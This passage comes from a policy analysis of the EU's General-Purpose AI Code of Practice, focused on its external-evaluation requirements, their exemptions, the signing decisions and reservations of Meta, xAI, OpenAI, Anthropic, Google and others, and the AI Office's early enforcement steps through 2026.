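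The exemption depends on failing to "appoint" an evaluator, which is easier than failing to find one because negotiations could break down over the fee or the dates. The March draft's loophole on confidentiality also remains, so a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. The developer would still have to describe its search in the Model Report, at least if no evaluator took part in assessing any risk, and it could not use this exemption to avoid giving researchers access after release.

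### An invented example

Suppose a company that has signed the code releases its first model with systemic risk in 2026. It has no earlier model of its own to use as a reference and lacks the necessary information about anyone else's, so it must have the model externally evaluated for each of the four specified risks and any others it identifies. It finds evaluators for three of the four, but a call open for 20 business days attracts nobody qualified to test for harmful manipulation. For that risk, it relies on its own tests, widens its safety margin and explains this to the AI Office.

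Five months later, the company trains the model further on programming and releases the result as Model 1.1. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says that later work by the original developer never creates a new model. But a material change in capabilities still requires a new full assessment before the changed version goes on the market. In the company's tests, the score for finding software vulnerabilities has risen from 31% to 38%, and no other score has changed.

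That increase is well outside a negligible margin of error. The company needs external evaluators for the risk of cyberattacks unless it can show that the increase does not materially raise that risk. It can claim the exemption for the other risks, with Model 1 as its reference.

A year later, the company trains Model 2 from scratch. It is far better at biology, programming and working unattended for days. The company probably can't claim an exemption for manipulation, even though the model's scores on short tests of persuasion haven't changed, because Model 2 can plan much further ahead and hold much longer conversations, which could foreseeably make it better at manipulating people. The company would then have to look for an evaluator again.

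| Risk | Model 1 | Model 1.1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Due | Exempt (similarly safe) | Due |
| Loss of control | Due | Exempt (similarly safe) | Due |
| Cyber offence | Due | Due | Due |
| Harmful manipulation | Exempt (no evaluator found) | Exempt (similarly safe) | Due, unless the search fails again |

No outsider tests Model 1 or Model 1.1 for manipulation before release. Model 1 is exempt because the company found nobody to test it, and Model 1.1 is exempt because it is similar to Model 1. Under the similarity exemption, the company also does not have to give researchers access to Model 1.1 after release for the three exempt risks.

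### Are the exemptions justified?

The AI Act partly supports the exemptions, because it requires codes of practice to keep measures proportionate to the risks. The code applies the same idea to testing in general. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that under the code, the results of lighter tests determine whether a developer must carry out more extensive ones.

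There are also good practical reasons to exempt some updates. Exemptions save the time of scarce evaluators. If every update needed four weeks of outside testing, developers would also have a reason to delay safety improvements. A company that had fixed a serious weakness in its safeguards would have to leave the weaker version on the market while evaluators tested the better one.

The exemption for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one is more necessary than it looks. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that the limited number of assessors may constrain the code's requirement. Without the exemption, a company could be unable to release a model through no fault of its own, and the few qualified evaluators could charge almost anything.

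These arguments justify having exemptions, but the exemptions could have been narrower. The drafters could have required the reference model to be one that outsiders had tested for the risk in question. Developers could still have released minor updates quickly after one external evaluation of the original. In the example, the company would have had to search again for someone to test Model 1.1 for manipulation, which would have taken little more than another public call.

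## Why Meta did not sign

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code, that it would not sign. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), Meta said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The press's quotations from the announcement do not mention external evaluation. Seven weeks later, Meta objected to the code's rules on external evaluators in a paper for the German government. But it had been asking since May for a pause of the whole AI Act, which is much more than a change to those rules.

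### From the second draft to the refusal

In a confidential lobby paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Corporate Europe Observatory quoted only these phrases from the paper, and they don't show which provisions Meta had in mind. In February, Kaplan said Meta would not sign that draft but left open whether it would sign a different one.

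Officially, Meta was still undecided that spring. Ania Helseth, who worked on AI policy for Meta in Brussels, said on the law firm Hogan Lovells' podcast *HL Influencers* that she could not give the company's position before the final draft came out. She complained that companies struggled to be heard because so many people took part in the drafting, although "ultimately the rules are just for you". Meta had better access than most participants, however, because it was invited to the developers' workshops. Helseth wanted the EU to pause the Act and then discuss what needed regulating.

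In May, Meta told German officials that fixing the draft code alone could not resolve its problems, which Meta called "emblematic of the issues with the AI Act itself". It asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for at least two years. Meta's German subsidiary made these arguments in a two-page paper that it sent to the digital ministry on 19 May, and later to members of parliament and the Economy Ministry. The paper is in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

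The chairs could rewrite the code but not the Act, so by then they may have had no way to satisfy Meta. Still, companies often ask for more than they expect to get, and Meta could have signed a code it disliked and kept campaigning against the Act.

Kaplan announced the refusal in a LinkedIn post that began "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes him as writing that the overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He said Meta had the same concerns as the European companies that had asked for a delay.

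### Was external evaluation a reason?

Kaplan's second reason was that the code went beyond the Act. This could refer to external evaluation, but it could equally refer to copyright or several other subjects. The quoted parts of his post do not name any provision of the code.

Meta was more specific in a three-page paper that it sent to the German Economy Ministry on 5 September 2025, a date recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026). It made three main complaints about the code:

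- **Open models:** the code seemed to require developers to assess and mitigate risks from systems that other people build on their models, which Meta considered unworkable for open-source developers.
- **External evaluators:** the code required access for outside researchers and evaluators, even to non-public versions of a model with fewer safeguards, although the Act "intentionally does not mandate third-party pre-deployment testing".
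- **Copyright:** the Copyright chapter imposed burdensome duties that went far beyond the Act.

External evaluation was therefore one of Meta's objections, presented as an example of the code exceeding the Act. But Meta did not say that this was why it had refused to sign, and it spent more of the paper on other documents, the Commission's guidelines and template for summaries of training data. The May paper does not mention external evaluation, and neither does the section on general-purpose models in Meta's 31-page October submission to the Commission.

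Meta also declined all three chapters, although providers can sign them separately. It could have signed the Transparency and Copyright chapters if it objected only to external evaluation, or all but the Copyright chapter if it objected only to copyright. Its complete refusal fits better with the opposition it expressed in May and again in October to the EU's rules for general-purpose models as a whole.

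It would therefore be wrong to call Meta's decision a refusal of external testing. A company can also oppose a requirement to use outside evaluators and still hire them voluntarily.

### Meta's case for refusing

Meta's best argument concerns open models. At the time, Meta let people download the weights of Llama, its main family of models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this with downloaded copies, and users can retrain those copies or remove their safeguards.

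Meta wrote that people had downloaded Llama more than a billion times and that it could not track or anticipate every use. Signatories of the code commit to keep assessing a model's risks after release, so Meta would have promised to manage risks it could no longer observe well or control. The AI Office could later have decided that Meta had broken that promise.

Signing also offered limited protection, because the AI Office can still question a company that has followed the code. Much of the code depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which a company and a regulator can easily interpret differently. Meta could reasonably have concluded that it would take on extra commitments and the regulator might still reject its evidence of compliance.

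Meta may also have had less to gain commercially from signing than its competitors. OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A signature helps to reassure businesses that the model they pay for complies with the law. Meta gave Llama away and earned most of its money from advertising, so a signature was probably worth less to it. This is an inference, and Meta did not give it as a reason.

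### Open models under the Act and the code

Much of the difficulty with open models comes from Article 55, which requires Meta to deal with risks from a model's use whether or not it signs the code. SiliconANGLE's *Meta won’t implement voluntary AI guidelines proposed by EU* (2025) reported that the Commission published guidelines on the day of Kaplan's post that exempt some open-source models from some provisions. But the systemic-risk duties have no such exemption, so by not signing, Meta avoided only the code's detailed instructions for carrying them out.

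The code makes one part of external evaluation easier for open developers, because it accepts publishing a model's weights as one way to give outside researchers deeper access after release. Anyone with the weights can study the model's internals or train away its safeguards. Meta's worry about showing outsiders a less protected version therefore applies mainly to models whose weights it has not published.

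The code also requires signatories to protect a model's parameters, including its weights, from unauthorised access, according to *Navigating the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm RPC. This need not conflict with releasing the weights openly. The protection can only matter until the developer publishes them, and a company that plans to do so still has good reason to prevent a theft before it has finished testing.

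External evaluation before release is a real burden for any developer, but it is more valuable for an open one. If a closed developer discovers after launch that its model can help someone build a weapon, it can restrict or withdraw the model, whereas Meta could not recall a billion downloads. If Meta can't follow what people do with its models after release, testing them beforehand is its last good chance to prevent harm. Its best argument against continuing duties after release therefore supports the kind of testing it criticised in September.

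### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Meta was right that the code includes measures the Act does not spell out, such as outside evaluation before release and free access for researchers afterwards. But the disputed wording of Recital 114 does not fully support Meta's claim that lawmakers intentionally left outside testing optional.

Meta also objected to measures in the Copyright chapter. One requires developers to respect "other appropriate machine-readable protocols" through which rightsholders refuse the use of their work, without specifying which protocols count. Another concerns automatic notifications to rightsholders about web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. The Act requires a copyright policy but leaves such details open, so these measures can be seen as new duties or as a reasonable account of what a good policy contains.

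The chairs did not necessarily exceed their mandate by going further than the Act. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, points out that under Article 56 the code must cover "at least" the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which seems to leave room for more. But Article 56 only allows the AI Office to invite providers to adhere to the code, so Meta was free to decline measures that the law does not require and comply with the law in another way.

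Kaplan's other reason, legal uncertainty, is harder to defend. A company that stays outside the code is also uncertain about what the Commission will accept instead. Refusing to sign also did not protect Meta from the guidelines and training-data template it criticised in September. For example, Meta complained that the Commission might fine a provider for the year before 2 August 2026 if the provider could not show compliance by that date. On Meta's reading of the guidelines, it would still face that risk outside the code.

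Legal uncertainty can still explain the decision if Meta thought the code's wording would cause it more trouble than designing its own method and defending it to the AI Office. Meta has not publicly explained why it would think so.

### Complaints that the chairs had already met

Meta had called an earlier draft of the code overreach. The final version was in several ways closer to what the industry wanted than that draft, notably on the terms of evaluators' access and on large-scale discrimination.

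The chairs had made concessions on copyright too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the second draft called for checks on the copyright status of datasets obtained from others, while the third called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Meta later complained that the final code had replaced flexible "best efforts" wording with firm obligations. If that is right, the chairs reversed some of their concessions between March and July.

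The chairs had not made external evaluation optional, and the Commission had not agreed to pause the Act. Without the full text of Meta's paper on the second draft, outsiders can't say how many of the requests in it succeeded.

Like Meta, Google and Microsoft had argued that the drafts went beyond the Act, but both signed the final text. The argument about scope alone therefore can't explain Meta's refusal. Other reasons might include the problem of open weights, the smaller commercial benefit or a stronger wish to get rid of the rules altogether.

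### How the Commission and other developers responded

The Commission kept to its timetable and did not reopen the text. According to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, its position was that companies that did not sign the code might face more regulatory scrutiny.

When Kaplan published his post, OpenAI had already promised to sign, while Google and Anthropic had not said whether they would. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign once it had read the documents. He welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*). *Europe's New AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Google and Anthropic had also committed to signing by 30 July.

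Their decisions left Meta isolated among the largest American developers. If Google had also refused to sign, the Commission might have had to reconsider the code, but it could go ahead without one company.

Mistral AI signed the code, although its chief executive had asked for a two-year pause, as Meta had, and the company publishes the weights of many of its models. Asking for a pause and releasing weights evidently did not rule out signing. However, Mistral may have had less at stake in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

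### Meta's position since July 2025

Meta's demands became more sweeping after it refused to sign. In its October submission to the Commission, it asked the EU to delete the AI Act's whole chapter on general-purpose models, and ruled out guidance or targeted reform. It wanted the EU to regulate how people use AI instead of the models.

In that submission, Meta objected to the Act's evaluation duty itself, arguing that the "standardised protocols" required by Article 55 did not yet exist and that companies would respond with "performative assessments" instead of useful safety work. It said that complying with the rules for general-purpose models would require millions of euros and tens of full-time technical staff for each model release, but did not show how it had arrived at these figures.

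Meta is right that a requirement to follow standards makes little sense until those standards exist. But its preferred solution has a serious gap, because regulators can supervise a hospital or bank that builds a product on Llama but not somebody who downloads the weights in secret to plan an attack. The model's developer is the only company they can hold responsible for that danger beforehand.

Lawmakers did not adopt Meta's proposal when they amended the AI Act in July 2026.

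Meta moved from Llama to a new family of models, Muse, in April 2026, but its later entries in the German lobby register show no softer position. On 29 June 2026 the Deutscher Bundestag still listed Meta's request to revise the code. The full entry of 31 August, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), still included Meta's call to pause the Act and listed two more papers on that subject, which Meta had sent to the digital ministry in February and March.

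The entries are only modest evidence of what Meta thinks now, because a company can leave an old request in the register, and the register records lobbying, not signatures. If Meta does not release the weights of a new Muse model, it can monitor and withdraw that model much as OpenAI or Google can, and it loses its best reason for treating the code as unworkable.

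## xAI's partial signature and the reservations of full signatories

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also thought that the code overreached, but it signed the chapter that contains external evaluation and declined the other two. It announced this on X on 31 July 2025, thirteen days after Meta's refusal. It wrote that it "supports AI safety", as Shah reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. In the same post it called other parts of the AI Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as over-reach.

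The post named copyright but not transparency, so readers had to infer that xAI also objected to the Transparency chapter. Reuters asked the company, outside business hours, whether it would sign the other two chapters and got no answer. The Commission's list of signatories has since confirmed that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said xAI had "reluctantly agreed to support the Code of Practice", which makes the signature sound broader than it was.

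### What xAI accepted and what it declined

xAI made the same commitments on external evaluation as the companies that signed the whole code. Its post did not mention the external evaluation measure, which Google and Microsoft had spent months lobbying against.

xAI must still meet the legal duties behind the two chapters it declined. In its answers about signing, the European Commission said that a company opting out of a chapter loses the code's help in demonstrating compliance "in that respect", has to report its own measures to the AI Office and should explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggested a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code.

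xAI may therefore have to go through the Copyright chapter measure by measure even though it rejected it. If it ignores a type of opt-out signal that the chapter asks developers to respect, for instance, a gap analysis would show the difference and xAI would have to argue that its policy is adequate without it. Before the Commission confirmed the code, the law firm memo Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* called it uncertain whether investigators would use the code as a baseline. The suggested gap analysis makes it likely that they will at least start there.

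The Commission also warned that companies that have not signed the code may get more requests for information, and for access so that the AI Office can evaluate their models. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the code's benefits only for that chapter, so xAI should expect extra questions mostly about copyright and transparency. A developer that declined the Safety and Security chapter would avoid committing to hire outside evaluators of its own choosing, but would make it more likely that the AI Office would send evaluators instead.

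That is one reason for a company to sign this chapter even if it dislikes parts of it. Another is that Article 55 is so vague that a ready-made way to comply is very useful. xAI gave only its support for safety as a reason, and it may have been sincere.

Any developer could have left out external evaluation by signing only the Transparency and Copyright chapters. The Commission lists no large developer as having done so.

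### OpenAI: a condition about the text

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after the code came out, that it intended to sign, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It attached one condition, that the AI Board approve "the current version" in its upcoming assessment, which protected OpenAI against a late change to the text. The condition did not require any measure to be removed or softened, and it lapsed when the Commission and the AI Board confirmed the code.

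Most of OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is about business. OpenAI said EU countries were among its biggest markets and used the announcement to launch a European campaign for data centres, AI in schools, government partnerships and national start-up funds. It wrote that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe. It also wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups and smaller firms. This is a reservation of sorts, but it does not concern OpenAI's own duties.

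OpenAI came closer than the other signatories to discussing external evaluation. Among the safety practices it said it had developed, it listed its Red Teaming Network, which "brings in external experts to pressure-test our models". It did not mention the code's requirement, and membership of the network would not automatically make someone an independent evaluator under the code. An expert could give useful help with OpenAI's own tests for a few days without meeting the code's definition of independence.

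A year later, OpenAI wrote more about external evaluation in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026. It said it had "contributed to and endorsed" the code, and mentioned its collaborations with the American and British government institutes that test AI models and work on "third-party evaluation practices". It still asked for rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based", a phrase that is compatible with almost any position on how often outsiders should test a model.

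### Anthropic: flexibility

Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to the CADE Project's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its statement was the warmest of those by the large American developers. Anthropic wrote that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that its required safety frameworks built on the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic may have believed in the rules, but it also had an obvious interest in them, because rules that resemble what a company already does burden it less than its competitors.

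Anthropic qualified its support, saying that the Act and the code would help Europe "if thoughtfully implemented" and that the best policies were ones that could change with the technology. It said it had revised its own policy several times in under two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards was meant to stop. It added that the industry was still working out how to assess the risks the code covers, and that different risks needed different methods.

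This could be a request for lenient treatment, including on external evaluation. It could also be an ordinary observation about a young field, and Anthropic wanted the code to stay "robust" as well as responsive.

Anthropic's statement praises "third-party organizations", but its example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The role it describes is setting common safety practices and evaluation standards, which is quite different from independently testing a particular model. Anthropic did not mention the code's duty to use independent evaluators. The omission is weak evidence about its practice, since outsiders were already evaluating its models.

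### Google's three concerns

Google announced on 30 July, in a blog post by Kent Walker, that it would sign the code. Walker had criticised the draft in February. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google would not opt out of any measures.

In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Walker wrote that the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals "than where it began". Google was signing in the hope that the code, "as applied", would give Europeans quick access to good AI tools, which it estimated could add €1.4 trillion a year, or 8%, to the EU economy by 2034. But it remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, citing "departures from EU copyright law", "steps that slow approvals" and "requirements that expose trade secrets".

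The post does not mention external evaluation. We can only infer whether Google had it in mind, and the evidence that it did is stronger for its comment about trade secrets than for its comment about approvals.

In its February paper to the German Finance Ministry, Google had linked third-party assessment to exposed secrets and bottlenecks, and the July post contains a similar pair of concerns. In an interview before the Paris summit, Walker had singled out copyright and third-party model testing, so a reader could take the post as a more diplomatic version of the same list. The deeper access that evaluators can get under the final code also gives this reading some support.

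But other rules, such as those on training-data summaries and Model Reports, also require disclosure. The February paper discussed disclosure and trade secrets separately from third-party assessment, so Google was worried about secrets even apart from evaluators. Google probably meant several of these requirements, and external evaluation could well be one of them.

"Approvals" is harder to explain. Under the code, neither outside evaluators nor the AI Office have to approve a model before release. There are at least three things Google could have meant:

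- **Its own decision to release a model.** On this reading external evaluation is an obvious cause of delay, because the search for an evaluator and the test can take eight weeks or more, though the rest of the risk assessment takes time too.
- **A future approval by the regulator.** During the drafting, developers had worried that external assessment could turn into a pre-approval system. If the AI Office began to expect companies to wait for its reaction to a Model Report, that fear would come true without any change to the text.
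- **Procedures elsewhere in the Act.** Some high-risk systems need an outside body to assess them before they go on the market. Walker wrote about "the AI Act and Code" together, and The Decoder took his warning to be about parts of the Act.

The first danger on Google's list, "departures from EU copyright law", is slight evidence against the third reading. Google had complained for months about the code's copyright measures, so the phrase most likely refers to the code, and the next two items may too. Even if they do, the list does not single out external evaluation among the steps that take time.

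Walker also used the conditional, writing that such things "could chill" development in Europe, and promised to work with the AI Office to keep the code "proportionate". He may have been warning about how officials would apply the code more than complaining about its wording. Much depends on how they apply it, including how large an improvement still counts as minor and when an evaluator needs more than black-box access. Google would have good reason to register its concerns before the AI Office had decided any of those questions.

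Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* described both companies' announcements as coming "with strong reservations". That fits their tone, but the companies' commitments differed greatly, because xAI acted on its objections by not signing two of the three chapters, while Google signed them all.

### Microsoft: simplification

Microsoft's president said the company would probably sign the code, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Microsoft had signed by 31 July, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

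Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, explained the decision on LinkedIn. In the sentence CIO Dive (2025) quoted, she gave three reasons: building trust in Microsoft's models, supporting AI in Europe and demonstrating the company's compliance with EU law. Her reservation was that the Act is "a complex regulation that would benefit from simplification". This criticism is about the Act as a whole and does not mention external evaluation. It is also much milder than what Microsoft wrote to the German government in April, when it asked that external assessment be optional.

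Microsoft signed without getting that. Its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, had hinted that it might. In it, Microsoft criticised parts of the draft as too complex, too inflexible or beyond the Act, but welcomed several improvements and still saw the code as a potentially "agile and practical method" of showing compliance. A company with these views could decide that a code with some measures it dislikes is better than having to invent its own method.

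### Amazon and Mistral: signatures without public reasons

Amazon does not seem to have published a statement explaining its signature. The company was among the 26 signatories on the Commission's first list, which appeared on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

The nearest thing to an explanation from Amazon is *Building trust in AI* (2025), a June post by its cloud business, AWS. The post came out before the code was final, so it can't count as a reason for signing. In it, AWS supported the Act's goal of trustworthy AI and noted that Amazon had been among the first to join the AI Pact, an earlier set of voluntary pledges. AWS also noted that it had obtained accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such certification involves outsiders, but they check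 a company's management processes, not whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Mistral AI was the first leading developer to commit to the code, and MLex's report of 11 July described OpenAI as the second. Just over a week earlier, Mistral's chief executive had signed the letter asking for a two-year pause. The company may have wanted the pause and, when the Commission refused, preferred the code to the alternatives. Like Amazon, it seems to have given no public reasons for its decision, and its position on external evaluation is unknown.

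Some smaller companies were more enthusiastic. The German company Aleph Alpha wrote in *A Signature and a Stance* that the AI Office had invited it to contribute to the drafting, and it praised the code's transparency and proportionality. ServiceNow, which sells software to businesses, presented its signature as a reason for customers to trust its products. Enthusiasm is easier for companies without a model that poses systemic risk, because the duty of external evaluation does not apply to them. The Commission lets such companies sign the Safety and Security chapter, and expects those that do to specify which of their models they will apply it to.

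### What a reservation in a blog post is worth

In international law, a state that joins a treaty can sometimes enter a formal reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of a particular provision for that state. The companies' statements in July 2025 had no such effect. A company joins the code by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind it, such as a senior executive, and the only opt-out that the Commission's answers describe is from a whole chapter. The concerns Walker expressed therefore did not change Google's commitments on external evaluation.

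The Commission has said that for companies that adhere to the code, it will focus on monitoring whether they follow it. If Google released a much more capable model without external evaluators or a valid exemption, its earlier warning about delays would not be a defense. Because the code is voluntary, breaking a commitment would not automatically break the law. But Google would then have to show in some other way that it had met Article 55, and the blog post would not help with that either.

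The conditional phrases have no more legal force. OpenAI's condition concerned whether it would sign. Anthropic used "if thoughtfully implemented" in a prediction about what the rules will do for Europe, and Google used "as applied" when expressing a hope. Neither company said that its commitments would end if the AI Office disappointed it.

They would not need to say so, because a signatory can withdraw at any time. This gives the reservations some political weight, since a regulator that wants to keep its signatories has a reason to listen when one complains about delay or secrecy. It will hear such complaints in the signatories' taskforce. The AI Office must also review the code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign an updated version. The statements of July 2025 show what some of them are likely to ask for.

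The Commission itself softened the commitments, at least at first. It acknowledged that companies might need time to put everything in place, and said it would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation immediately after signing as a broken commitment. It would assume good faith and help them. Its example was cybersecurity, but the wording covers the whole code, including external evaluation. This applied to all signatories, whether or not they had expressed reservations.

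Signing also brought advantages, which help explain why companies signed a text they had criticised. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and xAI signed only one of the three chapters. But a signature given partly to gain these advantages is weak evidence that a company agrees with every measure it signed.

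### The signatories compared

The Commission's list began with 26 names and has since changed. A copy from April 2026 has 28 full signatories and one from 9 September 2026 has 21, with xAI listed separately in both. Between those dates, eight little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, disappeared from the list and one, AI Studio Delta, joined. The Commission gives no reason for the departures on the page. All six large developers discussed here as full signatories are on both lists. Arab 48's Arabic-language news report of 11 October 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, still named all of them except Amazon among its examples of companies on the list.

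The Commission's list does not break down signatures by chapter and notes only xAI as an exception, so the table treats the other signatories as having signed all three chapters. This is a safe assumption for the large developers, because the Commission would have had the same reason to note a chapter they left out as it did with xAI.

| Company | Chapters signed | Date made public | Stated condition or reservation | Position on external evaluation |
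|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three | 11 July 2025 | AI Board must approve the text unchanged; compliance should be simple for smaller firms | Cites its own network of outside experts but not the code's duty |
| Anthropic | All three | 21 July 2025 | Rules should be "thoughtfully implemented" and flexible | Praises third-party standard-setting; does not mention the duty |
| Google | All three | 30 July 2025 | Copyright, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets | Not mentioned, though the last two concerns may include it; opposed mandatory third-party assessment in February 2025 |
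| Microsoft | All three | 31 July 2025 | The AI Act needs simplification | Not mentioned in the quoted statement; asked in April 2025 for it to be optional |
| Amazon | All three | 1 August 2025 (Commission's list) | None known | None known |
| Mistral AI | All three | By 11 July 2025 | None known; its chief executive had asked for a two-year pause | None known |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | 31 July 2025 | Other parts harm innovation; copyright provisions overreach | Not mentioned; accepted as part of the chapter |

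## What signing and not signing have meant since August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fining developers, did not start until 2 August 2026. Three weeks later the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions, some of them about external evaluation. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines and no formal proceedings.

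### The first year

During this year, signatories could regularly discuss the code with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. Membership is optional, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reported that most signatories had joined.

Taskforce members can tell the AI Office what they consider a minor increase in capability, or an adequate number of outside researchers, before the office has to take a position on a particular model. Meta has no seat on the taskforce because it did not sign the code.

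Companies could also contact the AI Office individually. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, called the office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative".

SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explained that the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models, but only from 2027 for models already on the market. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so that model gets the extra year, but the Muse models of 2026 do not.

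Meta had complained that the Commission might later fine companies for breaches in the year before August 2026. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 allow it to impose a fine up to five years after a breach, or after a continuing breach ends, but don't specify whether breaches during that first year count. This matters less for a company that is still breaking the same rule, because the Commission can fine it for the current breach.

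### What the Commission can now demand

Signing does not change the maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It also does not limit the Commission's power to evaluate a model itself under Article 92. The AI Office must consult the AI Board first, according to the article's text as published on Better Regulation, but it does not need the developer's consent.

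The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for such an evaluation. The Commission can ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and it can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This goes well beyond the API-only access that developers had wanted for outside evaluators. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't routinely demand the weights.

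The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call (which may produce a standing list), directly from its scientific panel (an advisory body of 60 experts), or through procurement. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources. It must also consider contracts with the developer concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months.

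Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. If they did, the Commission could not use many of the most experienced evaluators, who already work for developers. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. This power is closer to the pre-approval system that developers had feared than anything in the code, though the Commission can use it only when there is already an apparent problem.

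The Commission is still building the capacity to use these powers. Virkkunen announced in July 2026 that the EU would expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, with the aim of having it working by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on testing and evaluation.

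### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that is too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that, according to the spokesman, the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

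Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received requests about safety, and about 20 had received requests about copyright and training data. Mondaq reported that the second group had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

A provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to the maximum for ignoring a "Simple request for information" or giving a false or incomplete answer. The title makes the request sound optional, perhaps because companies don't have to answer a "simple" request under the separate rules for AI systems.

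Mondaq lists "independent external model evaluations" among the subjects of the safety requests, alongside safety, security and the monitoring of released models. The questions are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office asked for evaluators' reports, reasons for using an exemption or just a general description.

In an October interview in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that advanced models were becoming harder to assess and that assessing them required expertise and enough time. She said the Commission had therefore sent companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluation along with the requests. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests.

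No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories. If any of the Chinese companies received the safety questions and the guidance, the AI Office was telling a company outside the code how to carry out external evaluation, which Article 55 does not mention. That would suggest that the office thinks the law itself can require such evaluation, a view developers had disputed during the drafting. But the Chinese companies may have received only the copyright questions.

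OpenAI and Anthropic received formal questions even though they had signed. Other developers may have avoided them through close contact with the AI Office. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said in August that the requests had not gone to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Signatories have more opportunities for such dialogue, but she did not limit it to them. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, so it is unclear whether Meta and xAI received requests.

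### What "other adequate means" require of Meta and xAI

Meta and, for two of the code's chapters, xAI must show compliance through "alternative adequate means". The Commission has not published a decision on those means, so there is no published example of what counts as adequate.

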